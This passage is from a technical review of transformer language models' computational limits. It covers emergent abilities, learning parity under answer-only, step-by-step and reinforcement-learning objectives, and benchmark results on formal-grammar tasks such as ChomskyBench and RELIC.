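In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers of each of several sizes on addition, changing only the random seed within each size. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. At many sizes the models formed two clusters, one mostly failing and the other mostly succeeding. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, but a graph with one model per size could show either a jump or a smooth rise. The clusters remained when the researchers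 measured loss instead of exact answers.

They also found that one-layer models never generalised to 40 digits at any width tried, despite being perfect at the training lengths. With eight heads per layer, highly successful models first appeared at three layers.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined sudden jumps in ability inside language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds at each size. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller ones never did. Models succeeded when their attention heads learned to look at the relevant earlier tokens. When the last model saved before a jump was given the attention patterns of 16 heads from the next saved model, it showed most of the improvement.

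So a jump can reflect a real change in how a model solves a task. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey the dispute in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and conclude that a curve of scores alone cannot establish such a change and that researchers should look for a mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also distinguishes real changes of mechanism from effects of the scoring and of a system's finite size.

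### What ordinary text rewards

If training determines which mechanisms a model acquires, the training text may explain why larger models do better on some patterns and not others. Human syntax seems to need only mildly context-sensitive grammars. If so, learning patterns up to that level would help a model predict ordinary sentences, but learning to simulate an arbitrary linear-bounded automaton rarely would.

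The evidence about syntax comes largely from Swiss German, where some verbs take dative objects and others accusative ones. A subordinate clause can list all the dative nouns, then all the accusative nouns, then the matching verbs in the same order. Shieber (1985) used clauses like these to prove that the language is not context-free. There must be as many dative nouns as verbs that take the dative, and likewise for the accusative, which gives the pattern aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. Dutch has similar crossing links but no case marking on the nouns, so its strings show only that the nouns and verbs are equal in number, which a context-free grammar can handle (Kallmeyer, 2011, *Natural Languages and CFG*).

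Linguists still debate whether the mildly context-sensitive class, which goes back to Joshi's 1985 chapter *Tree adjoining grammars*, is enough to describe natural languages. *The linguistic relevance of MCFLs* includes a section on challenges to this view. One proposed exception is Mandarin number names, which can contain several runs of the word for "trillion", each shorter than the last, though a program can easily check even that pattern.

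Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, give a formula that makes the idea of reward more precise. Suppose a grammar produces one of several kinds of string, the i-th with probability pᵢ, and the model treats each kind the same way wherever it occurs. The loss that better predictions could remove is then

D = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + … + pₖDₖ

where Dᵢ is the avoidable loss on the i-th kind. If one passage in 100,000 needs a long computation and the model loses 2 avoidable bits on it, learning the computation perfectly lowers the average loss by only 0.00002 bits per passage. Training will usually find larger savings elsewhere.

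Size could still help, because a larger model has room for rarer patterns. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed artificial biographies into web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Memorisation improved suddenly with either a larger share or a larger model. If rare computations behave like rare facts, a bigger model would learn common patterns first and unusual ones much later. However, memorising biographies is very different from learning an algorithm.

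The explanation also gives no reason for the boundary to fall at the mildly context-sensitive class. English rarely nests clauses deeply, so a model trained on ordinary text gains little from learning a fully general context-free rule, let alone a mildly context-sensitive one. Even frequent reward for following a rule doesn't ensure that a model learns it in general, since the transformers trained on ww failed on strings just longer than those in training. The content of the text better explains which patterns a model learns at ordinary lengths than why it would stop at a particular grammar class.

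### Code and mathematics as a test

Large language models also train on code and mathematics, which might reward more general computation, although much of the syntax does not. Schulz and colleagues treat programming languages and arithmetic expressions as largely context-free. Their small transformers coped with long beginnings of strings and had trouble mainly with deep nesting, which was rare in the training data. If each level has a 30% chance of containing another, only about six expressions in a million go ten levels deeper.

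Predicting a program's output is much harder than continuing its source code, because it can require running the program. Training on many programs and their outputs would therefore reward general computation. But if the text gives only the program and its result, the model must compute the result in a single pass, which limits it to TC0. The model is more likely to succeed if the text also shows the intermediate steps.

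Some early examples of emergence support this. In the list by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in a prompt. For LaMDA models fine-tuned on eight-digit addition, writing out the steps began to help at only 40 million parameters. The comparison is uneven because only the LaMDA models were fine-tuned on the task, but it suggests that writing out the steps can substitute for a large increase in model size.

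Training data full of worked steps may still not be enough for transformers to learn context-sensitive computation. Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row gets its new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. With enough possible values per cell, a row as long as the input can simulate any deterministic linear-bounded automaton. The training text wrote out the rows one after another, so computing correctly helped to predict almost every token. The models learned smoothly with short rows but abruptly with longer ones. With 512 cells per row, they learned only after the researchers biased their attention towards the relevant cells, and then they learned immediately.

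This suggests that missing data is not the whole explanation, because the text contained every step and the model still did not learn which parts of it to attend to. The explanation is harder to test in large language models because the biggest developers do not publish how much of their training text consists of worked computations. Many of these models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct final answer even when the problem is rare in ordinary text.

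## Parity under three training objectives

Two transformers with the same depth and width can learn very different abilities if one trains on final answers and the other on worked steps. Parity is a convenient task for comparing training objectives. The model receives a string of bits and outputs whether the number of 1s is odd, as in 10110. Parity is a regular language in TC0, so the TC0 limit on a single forward pass does not rule it out.

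Even so, transformers rarely learn parity in a way that generalises to strings longer than those in training. The theory of length generalisation predicts this, because parity has no C-RASP program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reports that transformers scored above 96% on longer strings for majority vote but did not generalise on variants of parity.

### Why longer strings leave less room for error

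Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that self-attention cannot model languages like parity unless the number of layers or heads grows with the input. With ordinary softmax attention, the cause is averaging, which also hurt transformers on the ring task. Flipping any bit reverses a string's parity, but in a string of n bits it changes the transformer's output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n.

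Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a transformer can still give the right answer at every length, though by a smaller and smaller margin. Their two-layer model finds the share of 1s by attending evenly to the whole string. It then marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s, and the second layer checks whether that position is odd or even. For 10110, it marks position 3. The model's final number is positive for "odd" and negative for "even". For strings of odd length m, it is

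±2 tanh(c)/(m + 1)²

where c is a constant that the designer chooses. With c = 1, the margins are:

| Length of string | Final number | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | ±0.015 | 50.4% |
| 99 | ±0.00015 | 50.004% |
| 999 | ±0.0000015 | 50.00004% |

Suppose the trained weights are slightly off, so that the final number is always 0.001 too high. The model still classifies every 9-bit string correctly, but it classifies every 99-bit string as odd, so its accuracy at that length falls to 50%.

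Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector, can magnify the margin. Chiang and Cholak used it to make the model arbitrarily confident on inputs of any length, but only by leaving out a small constant that practical implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity with softmax attention and no layer normalisation, and proved that one layer is never enough.

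The proof for one-layer transformers uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 1 for reporting the first bit, about 8 for a majority vote and 101 for parity. A one-layer transformer's average sensitivity can grow only about as fast as the square root of the length.

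Deeper transformers can be more sensitive, but Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this makes them fragile. If a transformer computes parity, with answers of −1 and 1, a tiny random change to its weights will change its output on long enough strings. The average squared change is close to 1 or more, as large as if the transformer answered 0 every time. The theorem applies to unmasked transformers whose width is more than 12 times their number of layers, which is typical of real models. It covers very long strings but doesn't specify how long they must be.

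### Predicting only the answer

Training on the answer alone can work for short strings of a single length. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on lengths from 4 to 30 and measured how much small changes to the weights disturbed the output. For parity, this fragility rose steadily with length. For the majority and first-bit tasks, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, fragility jumped when the loss fell to zero. Gradient descent had found a solution that even a slight error in the weights would ruin on long enough strings.

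Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a harder version in which only some of the bits count and the model has to discover which. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible choices. A nearly correct choice scores no better than chance, because any two different choices give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, even if they differ by a single bit. The gradient therefore provides almost no information about which bits count.

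Kim and Suzuki proved that, with exponentially many samples, no gradient method trained only on the answers can predict parity much better than guessing after a polynomial number of steps. The proof assumes that the gradients contain tiny errors chosen by an adversary and that the method cannot compare samples with each other. Parity is easy for methods that can compare samples, such as Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations. For 64 bits, it needs about 64 samples and 260,000 operations, ignoring constant factors.

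In one experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained on 100,000 strings of 64 bits each to predict the parity of 32 of those bits. Its outputs settled close to 0, halfway between the two possible answers, and using several layers did not help.

More data can even slow learning. In *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a GPT-style transformer reliably learned the parity of 16 bits within 10,000 training steps when it reused 8,000 examples. With fresh examples throughout, it failed above 10 bits within the same limit. Kim and Suzuki's analysis suggests a possible reason. In a small sample, the parities of different sets of bits no longer agree exactly half the time, and these accidental differences may give the gradient a useful signal.

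Extra width does not obviously help either, according to Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They count the strings on which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has none, while a majority vote has exponentially many. For a transformer with width D and L layers, random weights almost surely miss every function that has fewer than

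N^((D − 1)/2L − 5)

such strings at large lengths N. With 6 layers and a width of 512, the exponent is about 38. Doubling the width raises it to about 80, so this bias against parity becomes stronger as the model widens.

Kövér and colleagues call such functions "provably unlearnable", a stronger claim than the evidence supports at ordinary lengths. The same theorem rules out reporting the first bit, which transformers learn well in practice. The theorem also applies to randomly chosen weights, so for trained models Kövér and colleagues rely on experiments in which the bias persisted after training.

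### Predicting every step

Parity becomes much easier if the training text includes the running answer after each bit. For 10110, the running answers are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each step depends only on the previous step and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays constant regardless of string length. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these steps, its fragility remained low even at lengths of around 300.

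*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If the training data contain every intermediate token, a learner can treat each one as a separate prediction problem. Even linear predictors, which choose each token from a weighted sum of the earlier ones, can then learn any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently.

For parity, a linear predictor can write the number of 1s in binary, starting with the highest digit. Suppose a string of seven bits has five 1s:

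| Test | Token written |
|---|---|
| Is 5 at least 4? | 1 |
| Is the remaining 1 at least 2? | 0 |
| Is the remaining 1 at least 1? | 1 |

The tokens 101 represent five in binary, and the last digit gives the parity. A string of 1,000 bits needs only ten tokens. Adding such a small number of tokens doesn't increase computing power, but it divides the computation into parts that the model can learn in training.

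The theorem requires data with correct steps, and producing those steps may take a lot of work or be impossible. Using fewer steps makes each one harder to learn. Combining 64 bits two at a time takes 63 steps, and the first step has about 2,000 possible pairs. Combining them eight at a time takes nine steps, but the first step has 4.4 billion possible groups.

Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn all the steps of computing parity in a single gradient update, given slightly more than d² samples of d-bit strings. The transformer combines the relevant bits by the same pairing scheme that works for permutations. For 64 bits, d² is 4,096, though the theorem ignores constant factors and assumes that d is large.

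One update is enough because a correct pair of inputs is easy to distinguish from a wrong one. If the bits are written as −1 and 1, the parity of two bits is their product. The product of the two correct inputs and the step's correct result is therefore 1 on every sample, so the sum over 100,000 samples is 100,000. For a wrong pair, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the sum is typically around 300 or −300.

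The proof leaves little for the model to learn. The model's feed-forward layer can already combine two bits, its attention depends only on position, and the number of relevant bits is a power of two. Training only has to find which two earlier tokens the model should read at each step.

The proof also uses teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own. Kim and Suzuki proved that a model can learn from its own steps in log₂ k updates when the parity depends on k bits, or five updates for 32 bits. This version needs a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones give useful results, and training still compares every step with the correct value. In the 64-bit experiment, models trained with either teacher forcing or the filter solved the task. A model with neither improved on the early steps but never predicted the final answer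 better than chance.

Neither proof gives a transformer that recognises parity at every length. Malach's predictors have separate weights for each output position, and Kim and Suzuki's model has separate attention weights for each pair of positions, so a model trained on 64 bits has no trained weights for a 65th.

### When correct steps teach a shortcut

Teacher forcing can also prevent a model from learning the intended method. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a simple path-finding task. Several paths lead away from a central starting point, and only one reaches the goal. The prompt lists all the links, and the model has to write the path from start to goal.

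During training, the model is given the correct path so far. After the first move, it can predict each later point by looking up the only link that leads onward, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Because the shortcut already fits the later points, they no longer help the model learn to search for the goal. Only the first move still requires a search, and training on that single token was not enough for the model to learn how. Both transformers and Mamba failed on new examples of the kind they had trained on. With five paths, a random first move is right one time in five.

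*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how a wrong first step can lead to more errors when the model generates its own answer. The model has trained only on correct beginnings, so the mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

Next-token models can in principle represent any distribution of text, so Bachmann and Nagarajan do not blame the models themselves. When they hid the correct path and trained the model to predict several tokens at once, it solved the task in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy did not work consistently, but still counts it as evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

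Malach's theorem suggests changing the data instead. If the model first writes the path backwards from the goal, every token follows easily from the earlier ones, because only one link leads back from each point. Each running parity also follows easily from the earlier tokens. But if the training text put the answer before the running parities, the first token would be as hard to learn as in direct prediction, and the model could copy the answer at the end.

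### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning can train a model to use intermediate steps without marking each one as right or wrong. The model writes some text and an answer, and training makes responses with correct answers more likely. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested this on the parity of 50 bits. They first trained transformers by next-token prediction on a mixture of examples, some with all the running parities and others with only the answer.

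When a quarter of the examples showed the steps, the models still scored about 50% after nearly 13 million examples. They had learned to write the steps correctly but did not do so when they always chose the most likely token. The first token matches the first running parity in all the examples with steps and half of those without, or 62.5% of the total. Of these, 40% continue after that token and 60% stop, so the most likely choice is to stop. The models start writing the steps only when more than a third of the examples show them.

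Rewarding correct answers fixes this quickly. A long response is always correct and a short guess is correct half the time, so each round of training on the correct responses doubles the odds of a long one. From 25%, the share of long responses rises to 40% after one round, which is above the threshold. From 1%, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after very little reinforcement learning, while the responses grew from one token to 50.

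Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that a simplified linear model can learn parity this way in a polynomial number of training steps, as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare. The proof uses a reward that checks every step of the solution, but the transformers also succeeded when the reward checked only the answer.

Reinforcement learning failed when the models had not yet learned the steps. On multiplication of seven-digit numbers, with steps in only 10% of the examples, none of three runs learned from those long examples, and reinforcement learning did not help. With five-digit numbers and steps in 25% of the examples, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from almost zero to 100%. The models could already produce correct solutions beforehand when they sampled tokens from their output probabilities, so this was not a new ability.

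Models can sometimes find useful steps that no training example shows. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task with two separate chains of points. The input lists the links in any order and gives a starting point, and the model must name the end of that point's chain. Training rewards only the correct end point. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain one point at a time, although much longer routes would earn the same reward.

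Training with a reward works only if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. These examples need few steps, so the reward gives a clear signal about which steps help. The model then applies the same method from starting points further back than any it trained on. Without these examples, its behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training. The proof also assumes the model starts with some slight ability, which the reward strengthens.

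### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to large language models. They often compare models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, pass@1 should rise, but the original model should catch up when both get many attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025.

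Later experiments have found it too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that this kind of training "does not expand" what a model can do. The drop is weak evidence, however. The two pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so they may differ by a single problem.

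*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of them on the first sampled attempt. But training for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408, and the paper attributes some gains of this kind to better reasoning.

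The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities comes from models that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied the number of attempts and the number of interactions with the tools. The trained model's lead over the original grew with more attempts. But the training mainly made the model more likely to use strategies it already used sometimes, especially better ways of combining the information it had retrieved.

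Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble going further because when every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can overcome this. That fits the proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which easy examples made the harder ones learnable. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on worked solutions from a stronger model also increases the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts.

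The dispute is partly about what pass@k measures. A model that guesses at random on every parity question has a pass@64 of almost 100%, while a model that can solve a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 6% chance of solving it within 64. Making such a rare success reliable adds no new solution, but it matters a great deal for recognising a language, which requires the right answer on every string.

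### What the objective cannot change

The three objectives lead to different solutions for parity, all of which a transformer can express. Training a model to predict only the answer favors a single-pass solution, which training seldom finds for long inputs. Training it to predict every step teaches it to write out the intermediate steps. Rewarding correct answers can make a model write out these steps more often, or sometimes lead it to discover them.

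Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that following their chains is at least as hard as tracking five items through swaps. Therefore, unless TC0 = NC1, no setting of the weights lets a log-precision transformer of fixed depth reliably name the end of long chains in a single pass, so no training method can produce one that does.

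## Large language models tested across the grammar classes

People usually describe a task to a large language model in a prompt, without training it on examples of that task. Tests of formal languages can work the same way, with a prompt that gives the model the rules of a machine or grammar to follow. Following given rules is a different skill from learning a single language from thousands of strings.

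### ChomskyBench

In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (April 2026), Dong, Xiao and colleagues introduced ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks at five levels: regular, deterministic context-free (where a pushdown automaton has at most one possible move at each step), nondeterministic context-free, context-sensitive and recursively enumerable. They tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025, all without tools.

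ChomskyBench has no separate level for mildly context-sensitive or indexed languages, so it can't show whether a model can handle languages beyond the indexed class. One of its examples of a context-sensitive task is aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is only mildly context-sensitive.

In many tasks, the model must trace a machine's run and report several facts about it. A program checks the answer, and a task counts as correct only if every part is right.

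The paper's sample task comes from the context-sensitive level. The prompt lists sixteen rules for a linear-bounded automaton that is supposed to accept even-length palindromes. For the input abba, the model must give the number of steps the machine takes, its final state and how many marks of two kinds it leaves on the tape. Even-length palindromes form a context-free language, so the task is context-sensitive only in the type of machine it uses.

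The printed rules are also faulty. In one state, the machine has two rules for reading an a, one that moves right and one that marks the a and turns back. After matching the outer pair of letters, the machine has no rule for the marks it meets on its next trip, so no choice of rules leads it to accept abba. The checking program has an extra input, the directions the head has moved so far, that helps it choose between rules. A model that followed the prompt exactly could therefore get the task wrong. One example can't show how common such faults are, but Dong's team chose it to represent the benchmark.

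### How few tasks separate the levels

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance is "strictly stratified" by the hierarchy, with a sharp drop from context-free to context-sensitive languages. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy falls from 0.238 (5 of 21 tasks) on nondeterministic context-free tasks to 0.071 (2 of 28) on context-sensitive ones.

The table gives the number of tasks that some of the models solved:

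| Model | Regular (24) | Deterministic context-free (29) | Nondeterministic context-free (21) | Context-sensitive (28) | Recursively enumerable (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all twelve models | 22% | 13% | 16% | 10% | 11% |

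These are the level sizes that fit the published scores. They add up to 125 instead of 115, and three differ from those given in the paper.

If Sonnet 4's seven correct answers had been spread at random across the 49 tasks, at least five would have fallen on the 21 context-free tasks about one time in nine. An 80% chance of detecting a drop this large would require around 70 tasks at each level.

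Other models don't show the drop. GPT-5 solved 21% of the context-sensitive tasks and 7% of the deterministic context-free ones, while o3 solved 25% and 21% respectively. Seven of the twelve models did better on recursively enumerable tasks than on context-sensitive ones, though sometimes by a tiny margin. On average, scores fell most from regular to context-free tasks.

The amount of work in each task may explain the scores better than its grammar class. Most models took longest on the context-sensitive tasks. For example, o3 averaged 77 seconds on them and 40 on recursively enumerable ones. Dong and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by using strings of similar length at every level. But a finite automaton reads 20 symbols in 20 steps, while a machine that checks a 20-letter palindrome by moving back and forth needs more than 200.

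ChomskyBench also includes results for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The version with 235 billion parameters solved 27 tasks (23.5%), while the one with 30 billion solved 6 (5.2%). Seventeen of the 21 extra tasks were regular or context-free. On context-sensitive tasks, the larger model solved four and the smaller one two (scores of 0.143 and 0.071). The benchmark is too small to show how much size helps at the context-sensitive level.

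Size was a poor predictor of performance across different model families. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, solved 24 tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion, solved 8.

### Thirty-two attempts at each task

Dong and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V3.1 32 attempts at each task, and separately tested its "thinking" mode, which writes a longer chain of thought. These are its scores in percent:

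| Method | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Nondeterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 6 | 18 | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| Most common answer of 32 | 5 | 23 | 35 | 15 | 13 |
| Any of 32 answers correct | 14 | 46 | 65 | 44 | 30 |
| One attempt, thinking mode | 21 | 14 | 19 | 4 | 9 |

With 32 attempts, the model solved 44% of the context-sensitive tasks but only 14% of the regular ones. In thinking mode, it did much better on regular tasks than on context-sensitive ones. How the experimenter runs and scores the model can therefore nearly reverse the levels' order of difficulty.

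Each doubling of the number of attempts raised the overall score by about five percentage points. Dong and colleagues saw no ceiling and concluded that the models face an efficiency barrier instead of an absolute limit on capability. They estimate that a score above 90% would take more than 10,000 attempts per task.

The lack of a ceiling is weak evidence of capability because something outside the model picks out the correct answer. In the palindrome task, a program could guess at random among the 2,500 possible answers with at most 50 steps, one of two final states and zero to four marks of each kind. If the correct answer is among them, 10,000 guesses would include it 98% of the time. The model's overall score was 39% when any correct answer counted, but 17% when only its most common answer counted.

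The low scores don't establish a capability limit either, because a chain of thought can in principle simulate all these machines and the runs are short. A system that checks each step separately provides better evidence for the efficiency view. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how such a system solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake. The system collected at least three answers for each step and chose between them by voting. This took more than three million answers, but sampling whole solutions until one was perfect would have been hopeless because errors accumulate. The success depended partly on an outside program, which divided the task into steps and counted the votes.

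### Judging strings by an unfamiliar grammar

Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, a benchmark paper published in July 2026, gave models a context-free grammar and a string and asked whether the grammar generates the string. A very small grammar of the same form would be:

```
S → A B      A → C A      A → t12
B → t30      C → t7
```

This grammar generates t12 t30, t7 t12 t30, t7 t7 t12 t30 and so on, so t7 t30 t12 is not in its language. The benchmark has 200 random grammars, the largest with hundreds of rules, and strings of 1 to 50 symbols. Because the grammars are new, a model can't have memorised their languages. The strings outside each language are random sequences of the grammar's symbols, which are easier to reject than near misses.

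The OpenAI models ran in April and May 2025. The best, o3, averaged 70.4%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and the full GPT-4.1 53.9%. Three open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters did no better than guessing, though their responses were limited to 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and may have been cut off.

Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of branching rules (those that replace a symbol with two others). All the models were close to chance as this number approached 500. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, mostly between 5 and 15 symbols. GPT-4.1 mini accepted nearly all the longest strings, while GPT-4.1 rejected most strings regardless of length.

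The standard parsing method takes a number of steps proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so going from 10 symbols to 50 multiplies the work by 125. The models' chains of thought grew longer only until the strings had about 4 to 12 symbols, then became shorter. Even at their longest, they used only about 10% of the allowed tokens.

Petty's team used GPT-5 to classify the methods that the GPT-4.1 models used in their written reasoning. Its classifications matched human judgments on 83% of 62 sampled responses. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features such as length. OpenAI doesn't reveal the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed a similar pattern, so the team infers that these models also began to guess.

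Giving up may be reasonable on the hardest problems, because with 500 rules and a string of 50 symbols, the standard method takes up to about 62 million steps, ignoring constant factors. That is far more than any of these models could write out. A well-written parser can skip many of those steps, since most rules don't apply at most places in the string. But accuracy was already falling on strings of 10 symbols, which take far fewer steps.

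Petty and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the open models, the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, on grammars and strings labelled only with the correct answer, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. Similarly, in the parity experiments, models trained only on final answers rarely found a general method.

In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), Petty, Goe and Linzen tested newer models on translation. The prompt gives linked grammars for two artificial languages, and the model translates a sentence from one into the other. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy fell sharply with larger grammars and more gradually with longer sentences.

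### Comparing models by size

*Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, April 2026) found a much larger effect of size. Li, Chen and Yu invented small programming languages for controlling a robot and put each grammar in the prompt. They replaced keywords such as "loop" with meaningless labels so that models couldn't rely on patterns learned from ordinary programming languages. The main test used programs nested up to ten levels deep, with 200 examples per task.

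| Model | Correctly judges whether a program is valid | Writes a program that reaches a goal | Turns instructions into a program with the right structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 92% | 76.5% | 19% |
| GPT-5 nano | 70% | 71.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.5% | 90% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 60% | 10% |

The largest Qwen3 model judged validity well, but the two smaller ones did no better than guessing, which would give about 50% in the first column. These models differ in more than size, however. The 235B model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 32B model. GPT-5 mini also beat GPT-5.2 on two of the three tasks, although Li and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as the larger model.

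The jump from 51% to 92% might come from a general method for following nested rules, or from one that works only up to a certain depth. Li and colleagues varied depth for Mimo-V2-Flash but not for the Qwen3 models. The share of Mimo-V2-Flash's programs with exactly the right structure fell from 39% at depth 2 to 0.5% at depth 20.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) varied both model size and task length, but used an easier kind of task. The prompt listed words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed correct for more turns. But even the best model, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

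Larger models remained vulnerable to their own earlier errors. When Sinha's team inserted wrong totals into the conversation, even models with more than 200 billion parameters made more mistakes afterwards. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning didn't have this problem.

Written reasoning also increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn much more than size did. Without written reasoning, even the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy in September 2025, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Addition is in TC0, so these results measure how reliably a model carries out a long task and can't show that it reached a higher computational class.

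A model's average score also depends on the range of problems in the test. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes measuring the largest size up to which a model gets every single problem right. For multiplication, this "zero-error horizon" is the largest n for which the model correctly multiplies all pairs of numbers up to n:

| Model | Accuracy on products up to 99 × 99 | Zero-error horizon |
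|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2% | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 97.1% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.6% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 98.6% | 42 |

The two largest models have the same accuracy but different horizons. If the test stopped at 20 × 20, all four models would score 100%. The horizon also has a weakness, because a single mistake determines it. The 14B model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the wording of the prompt.

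The errors also changed as the models grew. In the smallest models, accuracy was higher on problems more common in a large collection of web text, which suggests memorisation. This link almost disappeared in the 32B and 72B models. The 32B model's first error was 34 × 29 = 1006 instead of 986, which looks like a mistake in carrying. Sato takes this as a sign that larger models had begun to use a rule for multiplication. But their horizons still ended at 33 and 42, so they didn't apply any such rule reliably.

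In January 2026, GPT-5.2 without written reasoning gave the correct parity for every string of up to four bits but got the five-bit string 11000 wrong. It judged every bracket string of up to ten characters correctly but got one with eleven wrong. It therefore stayed accurate up to a greater length on nested brackets, which are context-free, than on parity, which is regular and so belongs to a simpler class.

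### Newer models on longer runs

Scores on ChomskyBench and RELIC for models from the second half of 2026 don't appear to be available, but some tests published in late 2026 cover closely related tasks.

In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) had GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro simulate 116 random Turing machines. The machines had two to eight states, started with 8 to 64 symbols on the tape and halted after 8 to 128 steps. The prompt described how to carry out one step, and the model rewrote the whole tape after every step. A run ended at the first mistake.

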